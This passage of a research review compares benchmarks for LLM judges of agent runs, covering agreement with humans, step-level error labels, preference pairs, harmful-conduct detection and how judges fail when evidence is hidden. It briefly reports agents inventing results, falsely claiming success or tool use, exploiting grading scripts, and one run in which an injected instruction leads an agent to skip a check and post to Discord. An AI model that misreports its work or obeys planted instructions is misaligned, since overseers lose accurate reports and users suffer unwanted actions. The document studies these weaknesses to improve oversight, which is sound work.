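|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 58.7% | 68.2% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 52.9% | 68.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 53.2% | 62.6% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 47.6% | 71.4% |

Most judges gave the top alignment grade almost regardless of what the agent did. A score can fall below 50% because a judge that wrongly fails a run gets no credit for grading it.

Sun and colleagues argue that judges can tell better runs from worse ones but set the boundaries between grades in the wrong places. They base this on judges doing better when they only have to rank pairs of runs, but the difference is small. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.7% on ranking and 63.5% on grading, and Gemini 3 Flash was no better at ranking than at grading. Adjusting the boundaries would help some judges a little, but most of the weakness would remain.

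These scores also don't measure how well judges detect serious side effects. Only one successful run received the lowest alignment grade, for a lasting change the user did not want, and Sun and colleagues removed it from the benchmark as a safety concern. AgentRewardBench does label side effects, and the generative judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* had F1 scores of only 27% to 34% on those labels, though the test had just 19 positive cases.

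### Whether verifiers match human agreement

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with two older judges on both parts of CUAVerifierBench. They claim the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

| Verifier | In-house set: kappa | In-house set: FPR | In-house set: FNR | External set: kappa | External set: FPR | External set: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
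| **Universal Verifier** | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| **WebJudge** | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| **WebVoyager's judge** | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |

The Universal Verifier still has by far the highest kappa on the external set, which is the fairer test because the verifier's designers tuned it on the in-house set. The verifier keeps a clear lead when the older judges use the same underlying model. It accepts few failures but rejects about 31% of true successes, so it is better suited to filtering training data than to reporting success rates.

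A judge with a higher kappa can still give a less accurate success rate. On the in-house set, people labeled 58% of runs successful. The Universal Verifier would report about 40%, because nearly all its mistakes are wrong rejections. WebVoyager's judge has less than half the Universal Verifier's kappa but would report 63%, because its many wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel. On the external set, where people labeled only 16% of runs successful, its errors don't cancel, and it would report about 64%, compared with about 18% for the Universal Verifier.

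On the external set, the claim about human agreement holds only with the labels people gave after seeing the verifier's verdict, not with their earlier, independent labels. The comparison also favors the verifier because it measures the verifier against the combined label from two or three people, but each annotator against only one other person. A combined label should contain fewer mistakes than one person's, so a verifier as good as a typical annotator should agree with it more often than two annotators agree with each other.

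If annotators make independent mistakes at equal rates, their agreement before seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict implies that a new annotator would match their combined label on about 86% of runs. The verifier matched it on 79%. For the labels they gave after seeing the verdict, the same rough calculation gives about 88% for a new annotator, and the verifier matched 88% to 91%. The Universal Verifier is therefore about as good as one annotator if the later labels are correct, but worse if the earlier ones are.

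The same approach suggests that the best judges on other sets are slightly less accurate than a single annotator. On OSReward, the rate of disagreement between annotators implies that each was right about 91% of the time in the first round, compared with 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, the estimate is about 94% for each annotator, and the best judge scored 90.9%. These estimates probably overstate the annotators' accuracy, because they assume that annotators make mistakes independently.

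### Different runs, different scores

In WebVoyager's 2024 validation on 300 tasks, its judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time. Its kappa of 0.70 matched the agreement between human annotators, as was also claimed for the Universal Verifier. In a later comparison, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people 78.7% of the time and WebJudge 85.7%. On CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues found accuracies of 67% and 48% for WebVoyager's judge and 72% and 64% for WebJudge.

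Kappa fell partly because successes make up a small share of the external set. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the same error rates would give WebVoyager's judge a kappa of 0.28 instead of 0.13, still far below 0.70. The remaining difference could come from the newer tasks, Fara-7B's particular mistakes, stricter rules about what counts as success, the Universal Verifier's influence on the labels, or the judge's switch from GPT-4V in 2024 to GPT-4o in the later test. No experiment has separated these causes.

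A judge's precision can vary by task even when the judge and the agent's underlying model stay the same. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested a plain Gemini 3 Flash judge against the official graders of several benchmarks. Its precision was 79% on the phone tasks of AndroidWorld but 43% on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. Much of that difference arises because the agent succeeded less often on ScienceBoard. With AndroidWorld's success rate, precision on ScienceBoard would have been about 67%. The judge also accepted a larger share of failed attempts on ScienceBoard, 25% compared with 15% on AndroidWorld.

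Long runs are also harder to judge. In the OSWorld test by Sun and colleagues, the judges' false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on runs of more than 16 steps, and their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which are often not enough to confirm what happened earlier in a long task.

A judge trained on one platform may also do badly on another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested six judging methods, each with five underlying models, on runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9% across the 30 combinations, and a judge fine-tuned on web runs was less accurate than all of them.

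## Benchmarks that label steps, preferences and harms

A single success label gives every step of a run the same credit. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tool-use runs in which humans labeled each step. About 8% of the steps in its successful runs were mistakes, and about 45% of the steps in its failed runs were correct, so a developer who rewards whole runs by outcome rewards some mistakes and penalizes many correct steps. A success label also doesn't show which of two successful runs was better, or whether the agent did any harm along the way. Several newer benchmarks test whether verifiers can make these judgments.

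### Labels for each step

The forerunner, ProcessBench, is a set of about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that a verifier must find the earliest mistake in each solution or conclude that every step is correct.

AgentProcessBench applies the idea to agents that search the web, call functions and talk to customers. It has 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks. Two experts labeled each of the 8,509 agent steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect (such as opening a valid link that fails to load), and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

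Fan and colleagues use two metrics. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the verifier's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the verifier's first −1 falls on the same step as the human's, or in which neither assigns a −1.

Finding the first error and judging the outcome are different skills. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a booking to the cheapest flight on Friday.

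| Step | What the agent does | Human label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens the booking | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | searches Thursday's flights | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | picks the cheapest result | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | notices the date and searches Friday's flights | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | picks the cheapest Friday flight | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | books it | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Outcome** | | success | success | failure |

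Judge A gets the outcome right but misses the mistake. Judge B locates the first error exactly but overlooks the correction and gets the outcome wrong. Judge A has the higher step accuracy (67% against 50%) even though it flags no errors.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models. Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning did best, with 81.6% step accuracy and 65.8% first-error accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 70.1% and 58.3%. Because most steps are correct, a judge that, like Judge A, labeled every step +1 would average about 58% step accuracy, based on the published shares of correct steps. That is higher than Llama 3.3 70B's 54.4%.

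The strongest closed and open models both gave +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent does with the results later. On the longest quarter of runs, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

Models that labeled steps well usually judged outcomes well too, with a correlation of 0.81. But some Llama and Qwen models with similar outcome accuracy, around 57%, differed greatly in step accuracy, so an outcome benchmark is an unreliable way to choose a verifier for steps.

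The task is still hard for newer models. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) gave judges one chosen step from each of 250 of these runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 64.8% with a direct prompt and 68.6% when it had to cite evidence. These figures are not comparable with the 81.6% above because they are balanced accuracies.

Step labels can also mislead someone who uses them to compare agents. Qwen3-4B, the smallest agent in AgentProcessBench, had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes.

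### Rare mistakes in computer use

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUAStepBench, which is built from runs on phones, desktop computers and websites. It covers 278 tasks in 177 applications. People judged each run and labeled each of the 5,634 steps correct or wrong. *CUARewardBench* had labeled only 346 key actions.

CUAStepBench defines a mistake more narrowly than AgentProcessBench. It counts a step as wrong only if the step damages the final result or a later step uses its wrong result. If the agent in the flight example had noticed the date before picking a flight, the Thursday search would count as correct. Only about 500 of its steps, or 9%, are wrong, compared with roughly a third in AgentProcessBench.

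The best step labels came from SeekJudge, a system in which one model searches a text summary of the run and another examines single screenshots. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it found 43% of the wrong steps, and 49% of the steps it flagged were wrong, giving an F1 score of 45.7%. Its step accuracy works out to about 91%. A judge that never flags anything would have the same accuracy, so SeekJudge's leaderboard ranks judges by F1.

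But F1 depends on how common the positive class is, which makes scores on different tasks hard to compare. The same judge's F1 was 74.9% on outcomes, far higher than on steps, mostly because the positive class is more common among outcomes. About 52% of the runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would have an outcome F1 of 69%, while one that flagged every step would have a step F1 of only 16%. By Youden's J, which doesn't depend on class frequency, the judge was no worse at judging steps (about 0.39) than outcomes (about 0.35).

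The best judge of outcomes was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. Its verdicts were about 79% accurate, close to the 80.9% of an independent expert who labeled every run without seeing the existing labels. However, Wan and colleagues had already used the same Codex setup to look for suspicious labels. It flagged 51, and human reviewers corrected 12 of them, or 4% of the set. Those corrections probably moved the labels toward Codex's verdicts by more than the two-point gap between Codex and the expert.

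Wan and colleagues also selected runs on which an earlier SeekJudge setup was unsure. This makes the set harder than a random sample, but it also helps SeekJudge by removing any runs that it would have judged confidently and wrongly. The selection did not filter out rival judges' confident errors in the same way.

### Choosing the next action

Some verifiers have to judge an action before the agent takes it, for example when the agent is about to buy a nonrefundable ticket. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebRewardBench to test such verifiers. Each item shows a web page and five possible actions, one chosen by a human expert and four rejected alternatives. There are 707 items from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations, and 69 from WebArena.

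The main metric is mean reciprocal rank. An item scores 1 if the verifier ranks the expert's action first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5. Random ranking would average 46%. A stricter metric, trajectory accuracy, counts a run as correct only if the verifier ranks the expert's action first at every step.

| Verifier, on the WebArena items | Mean reciprocal rank | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|
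| **GPT-4o-mini** | 34.4% | 5% |
| **GPT-4o** | 59.2% | 15% |
| **GPT-4o with a checklist of subgoals** | 69.7% | 15% |
| **Web-Shepherd (8B) with a checklist** | 97.8% | 85% |

GPT-4o-mini ranked the actions worse than chance. Web-Shepherd did much better, but it had trained on 40,000 comparisons in the same format, on websites from the Mind2Web pool. The prompted models are also old. The trajectory scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs, so 85% would be 17 runs and 15% would be 3.

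An expert's action is not always the only good one. For example, clicking on a search box and typing straight into it can both be sensible. Kim, Chae and colleagues noticed this when they built their training data, and used rules to filter out such alternatives. If any remain in a benchmark of this kind, the benchmark penalizes a verifier for a reasonable choice.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a later set, WebPRMBench, that has the same format. The best verifier in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) scored 86.3% on WebPRMBench's single comparisons and 68.3% when it had to pick the best of all the candidates.

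### Preferences between whole runs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) released Plan-RewardBench in April 2026 in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. It tests whether an evaluator can pick the better of two complete runs that have the same task and tools. The 1,171 pairs belong to four families, each with its own criteria.

| Family | Pairs | What counts against a run | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | 484 | facts that the tools never returned, missing subtasks, repeated calls | 69% to 85%, depending on the subset |
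| **Recovery from errors** | 361 | retrying a failed call unchanged, giving up early, inventing a result | 75% |
| **Irrelevant or missing tools** | 275 | claiming to have used a tool without calling it, pointless calls | 76% |
| **Refusal** | 51 | helping with a harmful request, refusing too late, refusing a harmless request | 85% |

To make the labels, a panel of language models scored each run from 1 to 5 using written criteria for its family. Wang, Hu and colleagues then paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one, and kept the pair only if a separate comparison by a model gave the same order. About 30% of the runs contain a deliberate flaw, such as the agent ignoring a budget, and the rest are unaltered.

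A preference can separate runs that have the same outcome. Suppose two agents both give a correct weather forecast, but one fetches the same data three times. Both pass, but under the planning criteria the one without repeated calls is better. If two agents both fail to find a hotel, the one that admits it is better than the one that invents a hotel. Developers need such distinctions when every attempt at a task passes or every attempt fails, because success labels then provide no training signal.

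But comparing pairs of runs, like comparing pairs of short answers, can't measure a verifier's false positive rate. A verifier could prefer the honest hotel agent every time and still record both runs as successes. Pairs also can't measure an agent's success rate, because an agent can beat a weak rival on every task without completing any.

Qwen-Plus had the best average accuracy, 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Nine of the 21 verifiers scored between 68.5% and 70.0%, so their order means little. Accuracy also varied widely between subsets. GPT-5 was right on 84.8% of the refusal pairs but only 45.8% of the hardest planning pairs, which involve several turns of conversation. That subset has just 73 pairs, so GPT-5's score is consistent with guessing. In the average, the 51 refusal pairs count as much as the 361 recovery pairs.

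Wang, Hu and colleagues also looked at why judges chose the wrong run. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly, and they gave credit for retrying a failed call even when nothing had changed. When the user changed a requirement partway through, weak judges often favored the agent that carried out the original plan. An agent trained on such judgments could earn a higher reward by making unnecessary calls.

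### Runs with supplied instructions

Developers often give agents "skills", written instructions for a type of task that specify which tools to use and what requirements the result must meet. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 681 runs by agents with skills, on 50 tasks in eleven domains, including finance, robotics and office work. Each case includes the task, the skills, the record of the run and the files the agent produced. Han and colleagues kept only tasks with both passing and failing runs. They used 478 runs to improve a judge and held out 203, from 14 other tasks, for testing.

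The published rates imply that 47 of the 203 held-out runs are successes and 156 are failures.

| Judge | Successes accepted (of 47) | Failures accepted (of 156) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, direct** | 22 | 80 | 47.8% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct** | 40 | 106 | 58.6% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct** | 43 | 124 | 56.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric for the task** | 31 | 93 | 53.2% |
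| **Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that can inspect files** | 38 | 105 | 56.8% |
| **The same agent with refined inspection instructions** | 34 | 71 | 63.4% |

Access to the files barely helped Claude until it also had instructions on what to look for. An automated process wrote these instructions and revised them several times based on the judge's mistakes on the development runs. With the final instructions, the judge's raw accuracy was 14.8 points higher than without them, but its balanced accuracy was only 6.6 points higher, because much of the gain came from rejecting more runs in a set where 77% are failures. Its raw accuracy was still only 58.6%, well below the 77% it would have reached by rejecting every run.

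The true gain may be smaller still. Han and colleagues state that they never used the test labels to refine the instructions. However, they chose between versions using 36 cases that covered "all 14 task families". The test set has 14 tasks, while the development set has 36. If those cases came from the test set, the comparison favors the refined judge. The 203 runs also come from only 14 tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than runs on 203 separate tasks would.

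The labels come from the scripts that graded the original tasks, and people did not recheck them for this benchmark. A judge would therefore lose credit for accepting a valid result that the script rejected, or for rejecting a run in which the agent satisfied the script without doing the task. Labels of this kind can't be used to measure how well judges detect agents that exploit the test.

### Harmful conduct

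An agent can complete its task and still do harm, for instance by sending private data to a stranger. R-Judge (2024), an early benchmark that labels such conduct, has 564 short records averaging about five turns. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 longer records, 497 of them unsafe. In one of these, a hidden instruction in the material the agent reads leads it to skip a check and post an unverified summary to the chat service Discord.

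The runs in ATBench are simulated. A model plans a scenario around a chosen risk, and other models write the user's request, the tool results and the agent's replies. Li, Luo and colleagues also made safe versions of the scenarios, in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly, so a judge can't succeed just by recognizing a dangerous topic. Five reviewers checked the whole set and changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels.

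| Verifier | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 87% | 40% | 76.7% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 71% | 18% | 74.9% |
| **AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B** | 89% | 61% | 71.1% |
| **Llama Guard 4** | 31% | 17% | 41.7% |

On ATBench, GPT-5.4 has the highest F1, but Gemini 3 Flash is more accurate overall (76.4% against 73.7%) and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. A judge that flagged every run would have an F1 of 66%. Half the runs in ATBench are unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use. If 1% of an agent's runs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of GPT-5.4's alarms and 4% of Gemini's would be correct.

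Llama Guard was designed to screen conversations, and Llama Guard 3, an older version, detected only 4% of the unsafe runs. A filter that works on chat messages may therefore be almost useless on records of tool use.

For unsafe runs, ATBench also tests whether the judge can name where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm resulted. GPT-5.4 was right 33.6%, 13.5% and 30.2% of the time. Random guessing among the 8, 14 and 10 categories would be right 12.5%, 7% and 10% of the time. Only one answer per question counts as correct, even when others are plausible, and reviewers changed at least one of these labels on 129 of the 497 unsafe runs, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable alternative readings. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends the method to two widely used agent systems.

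### How far people agree on these labels

| Label | Set | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome of a run** | CUAVerifierBench | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| **Process of a run** | CUAVerifierBench | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| **Outcome of a run** | CUAStepBench | about 0.62 (calculated, one expert against the final labels) |
| **Each step** | AgentProcessBench | 0.77 |
| **Better of two runs** | Plan-RewardBench | 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusal |

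CUAVerifierBench gives the fairest comparison between process and outcome labels, because the same people gave both labels to the same runs. They agreed less on process than on outcome, perhaps partly because of the 0.8 cutoff for a process success.

The high agreement in AgentProcessBench suggests that people can label steps consistently when they have a narrow question and clear rules. But the rule about dependent steps also increases agreement, because two people who find the same first mistake will usually label the following steps the same way. The annotators also saw suggested labels from three language models. When a separate group relabeled 100 runs without those suggestions, they matched the original labels on 84% of steps, compared with 89% agreement between the original annotators.

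Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier and introduced little bias. The drop would also be expected if the suggestions had drawn both annotators toward the same answers. Of the 20 judges they tested, three were versions of GPT-5.2 and two were versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, both of which had supplied suggestions. If the suggestions influenced the annotators, these judges' scores would be higher as a result, although none of them came first.

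The figures for Plan-RewardBench come from an audit in which two people independently chose the better run in each of 291 pairs. Wang, Hu and colleagues take the high kappas as evidence that the benchmark's labels are reliable. But the kappas measure how well the two people agreed with each other, not with the labels, which came from language models. It would be more useful to know how often the people's final choices matched those labels.

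## Experiments that change what the verifier sees or how it runs

When two verifiers disagree about the same runs, the cause could be the model, the prompt or the evidence each one received. Several groups have separated these causes by keeping the runs and gold labels fixed and changing one part of the verifier at a time. They measure the change in accuracy and the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change in either direction. If 10% of verdicts flip and accuracy falls by 2 points, 6% went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

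### The agent's text and the screenshots

On OSReward, a judge normally sees the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Sun and colleagues changed this input in several ways. The last two columns below are calculated from the other figures.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts flipped | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove the agent's reasoning and actions** | −7.2 points | 22.7% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
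| **Remove only the reasoning** | −1.8 points | 11.6% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| **Show three screenshots instead of five** | under half a point | 5–7% | about 3% | about 3% |
| **Repeat the same judge with random sampling** | almost none | 6–9% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

Removing the text did several times as much damage on websites, where the agent's typed search terms often do not appear in the last few screenshots. Judges that saw from one to sixteen screenshots scored within two or three points of each other, with no trend. But these tests always left the judge at least one screenshot, while the text test removed all the text, so they don't show that judges could do without screenshots.

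Changing the screenshots flipped no more verdicts than asking the same judge twice. This slightly understates the screenshots' effect, because the repeats used a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness, and the screenshot tests did not. Flips at this rate mostly cancel out in an average score, but they matter more in training, where each verdict becomes a label for one run.

Repeated verdicts can differ by much more. *trajectory-judge* (2026) re-ran its judges on 400 runs after a software update and a change of output format. A judge that saw every step gave the same verdict on 392 runs, while a judge that saw only the outcome did so on 289. A judge with little evidence may change its verdict more easily, though the software or the format could also have affected one judge more than the other.

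The agent's text is useful evidence, but it can also lead a judge to accept a failure. An agent that misreads a page may state its mistaken belief as fact, act on it and report success, leaving a consistent account that only the screenshot contradicts. In one OSReward run, the agent recommended a documentary as recently popular although the page showed that it dated from 2017. On OSReward's hard set, judges missed failures caused by misread screens more often than planning failures, which are visible in the text. The judges' prompt already warned them that the history might wrongly claim success, so a general warning is evidently not enough.

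Sun and colleagues argue that judges accept too many failed runs because they rely on the text. The case studies support this, but the ablation (the test that removes part of the input) is weaker evidence. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text helped more often than it misled. Removing only the reasoning, which contains most of the agent's claims, corrected 4.9% of verdicts, not much more than repetition corrected by chance. A more direct test would add a false claim of success to failed runs and count how many more of them the judge accepted.

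Lù and colleagues found that adding evidence can lower a judge's precision. They gave a GPT-4o mini judge the agent's reasoning and actions, with or without two views of the final web page. Balanced accuracy here is calculated from the success rate of the whole AgentRewardBench set.

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 60.7% | 73.9% | 78% |
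| **Accessibility tree** | 61.5% | 86.1% | 83% |
| **Screenshot** | 64.5% | 78.3% | 81% |
| **Both** | 62.1% | 81.7% | 81% |

The paper concludes that the extra information distracted the judge. However, the judge separated successes from failures about as well with both views as with only the screenshot. With both views, it accepted more of the successful runs and more of the failed ones, which raised recall and lowered precision. The 2.4-point difference in precision could easily be chance.

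The best input also depended on the question. When asked whether the agent had got stuck repeating itself, the same judge found 59% of such runs from the agent's text alone, but only 18.5% when it also saw the final screenshot.

### When part of the run is hidden

A judge may receive an incomplete record because a tool bundles several operations into one action, an agent delegates part of the task to another agent, or the system shortens a long history to save space. Sheshanarayana and Goli tested whether correct verdicts remain correct after these changes, a property they call verification transport.

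They used 2,203 cases from AgentProcessBench, ATBench, Plan-RewardBench and AgentDojo, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. For each case they made up to three altered records:

- **Combined action:** one marker replaces a block of at least two tool calls and their results.
- **Delegated agent:** a marker indicates that another agent did part of the work, and hides that part.
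- **Shortened history:** a marker replaces earlier events, but the last tool call and its result remain.

The agents were not rerun, so the correct verdicts stayed the same. Seven models judged the original record, the altered record and a version with the hidden events restored. Of the verdicts that were right on the original record, 31.0% became wrong or missing when the altered record showed a combined action, 30.9% when it showed a delegated agent and 20.3% when it showed a shortened history. The first two figures should count as one finding, because both changes replace a block of events with a marker and differ mainly in the marker's label.

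More than half of the failures with a combined action were missing verdicts. The share depended heavily on how the judge worked:

| Way of judging | Became wrong | Became missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct verdict** | 15.8% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| **Check whether the evidence is sufficient, then decide or abstain** | 10.6% | 24.0% | 34.5% |
| **Decide, or first request the hidden events** | 17.5% | 7.5% | 25.0% |
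| **Audit the evidence-based verdict a second time** | 9.4% | 39.9% | 49.3% |
| **All four** | 13.4% | 17.7% | 31.0% |

A missing verdict is often better than a wrong one here, because a developer can send runs without a verdict to a person but has no way of noticing a confident wrong verdict. The evidence-based prompt told the judge to abstain if it could not see enough, so many of the missing verdicts counted as failures came from judges following instructions. Direct judging has the lowest total in the table because it almost never abstains, but it produced more wrong verdicts than the evidence-based method.

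Hiding evidence also made judges more lenient. On ATBench and AgentDojo, direct judges then accepted 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had accepted. The harm in a bad run may occur in one or two steps, and the record looks fine without them.

Letting the judge request the hidden events worked very well for some models. On AgentDojo with a combined action, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 95.2% of its correct verdicts when it had to check its evidence, but only 3.4% when it could ask for more. However, the seven models requested hidden events in only 37.4% of cases overall, and they often gave wrong verdicts without requesting any.

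Restoring the hidden events recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but lost 5.2% of those that had survived. The restored record is also a rough control for random variation. In the combined-action test, about 7% of the originally correct verdicts were still wrong or missing even after all the events were restored. Hidden evidence therefore accounts for roughly 24 of the 31 points, and by the same calculation for about 12 of the 20 points with a shortened history. Overall accuracy must have fallen by less than these figures, because they exclude any wrong verdicts that the altered record happened to correct.

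Sheshanarayana and Goli then varied how much of the record they restored, using two models on two of the benchmarks. Asking again with the same incomplete record recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts. Adding the names of the actions and tools in order raised this to 34–54%, and adding the full events raised it to 74–83%. A log of only the tools an agent called is therefore a poor substitute for the complete record.

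A separate test varied how much of a block was hidden. Hiding about a quarter of the evidence lost 17% to 24% of correct verdicts, and hiding three-quarters lost 21% to 31%. The amount hidden matters, but some of the loss from hiding a quarter is probably random variation.

The markers are a simplification, because a real system would usually replace the missing events with a summary or a report from the other agent. A good summary would help the judge, while a false one could mislead it just as an agent's claim of success can, so the effect could be larger or smaller in real systems.

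### Longer reasoning, more judges and finer scores

When Sun and colleagues ran four models as judges at two reasoning settings each, more reasoning helped the weak models more than the strong ones. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.4, or about four of the 1,019 runs. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found no consistent benefit from more reasoning for judges that use tools to inspect the environment. GPT-5-mini generally did better with medium effort than with low, but high effort was not reliably better than medium. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning than without it.

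Reconsidering a verdict can do harm. In the second audit that Sheshanarayana and Goli tested, the judge reviewed its first verdict without new evidence. On records with hidden events, this fixed 8.7% of the first verdicts that were wrong or missing but spoiled 28.5% of the correct ones, often by withdrawing them.

On OSReward, a majority vote among the top three judges gained only about one point over the best single judge, at several times the cost, because the judges tend to fail on the same runs. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 97% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve this, since judges from different model families agreed almost as much (average kappa 0.71) as judges from the same family (0.73).

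Sun and colleagues also report that on 99% of runs, at least one judge in their pool gave the correct verdict, and take this as a sign that better ways of combining judges could help. The figure is very weak evidence for that because there are only two possible verdicts, so a pool of one judge that accepts every run and one that rejects every run would reach 100%.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get more information from each judgment by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. An ordinary judge that scores runs from 1 to 5 reports only its most probable score. If it gives one run a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another run a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3, it reports 4 for both. The weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.9.

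Their method averages these continuous scores over repeated judgments and over several criteria:

score = (1 / CK) × Σ over C criteria, K repeats and G score levels of (probability of the level × its value).

They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, one successful and one failed. The ordinary judge gave both runs the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, and the continuous version never did. A single continuous judgment chose the successful run 74.7% of the time, about as often as the average of 16 ordinary judgments did. Repeating the continuous judgment 16 times raised this to 77.5%. In another test, judging on a single criterion gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, while averaging three criteria (whether the run met the specification, produced the right output and was free of errors) gave 78.3%.

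Breaking ties probably accounts for much of the improvement. In one pair of runs, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. In the successful run, the agent compared the old and new results on the real database, while in the failed run it tested only on a new database it had made. Over 100 repeats, the ordinary judge chose the successful run 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking those ties with a coin flip would give about 56 correct choices. The continuous score with 20 levels gave 77 correct choices and 23 wrong ones. That is an improvement for someone who always has to choose, but someone who could send ties to a person might prefer the ordinary judge, which made no wrong choices.

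The method also reduced errors on robot videos. Scores from RoboReward 8B, a reward model trained for robot tasks, differed from human scores by an average of 1.11 points. With continuous scores and eight repeats, the difference fell to 0.72. The test changed both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. Averaging also avoids extreme scores, which can reduce the error even if the model is no better at telling good runs from bad ones. But the method seems to help with ranking too. On pairs of robot videos, Qwen 3.6 35B chose the better video 87.4% of the time with this method and 70.8% as an ordinary judge.

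Averaging, like voting, removes random variation but not a mistake that the judge makes every time. Kwok and colleagues found that additional repeats helped less and less for this reason.

### How the Universal Verifier works

The changes so far leave the judge's basic design alone. Rosset and colleagues instead divided grading into many separate steps, each with its own prompt. Their Universal Verifier works as follows:

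1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run.
2. It scores the rubric using only the agent's text.
3. A model rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion, and keeps the few best screenshots for each.
4. It extracts evidence from those screenshots, drops criteria that turn out not to apply and corrects any false assumptions in the rubric.
5. It scores the rubric again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot counts.
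6. A separate check looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate.
7. A separate judgment decides whether the user's task was accomplished.
8. A final step identifies what went wrong and where.

In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run. The model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done, so Rosset and colleagues separated the two steps. They also told the model to include only what the task requires. In the concert task described earlier, the old rubric required ticket details and web links. The agent earned five points under both the old rubric and the new one, but the old rubric had nine points available, for a failing score of 0.56, and the new one had six, for a passing score of 0.83.

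Criteria also have to be independent, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys, and the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for the next step, where it correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer.

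Matching screenshots to criteria addresses a weakness in each of the older judges. WebVoyager's judge reads up to 30 screenshots at once and can miss the important one, while WebJudge keeps at most five for the whole run. The Universal Verifier keeps several for each criterion. In the face-wash task, the tenth screenshot best showed that the agent had identified the recommended product, and the last best showed its progress toward the purchase.

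To detect invented claims, the verifier scores the rubric first without screenshots and then with them. The text-only pass records what the agent claimed, and the second pass checks it. A model that sees the claim and the screenshots together may supply support that the agent never had. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the paper's abstract, which was on the agent's screen, gave 2.8%.

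The check for side effects is separate because a rubric can't list everything that might go wrong. One user asked only for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, but the agent added the part to the shopping cart.

A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls, although most can run at the same time.

### Separating the design from the model

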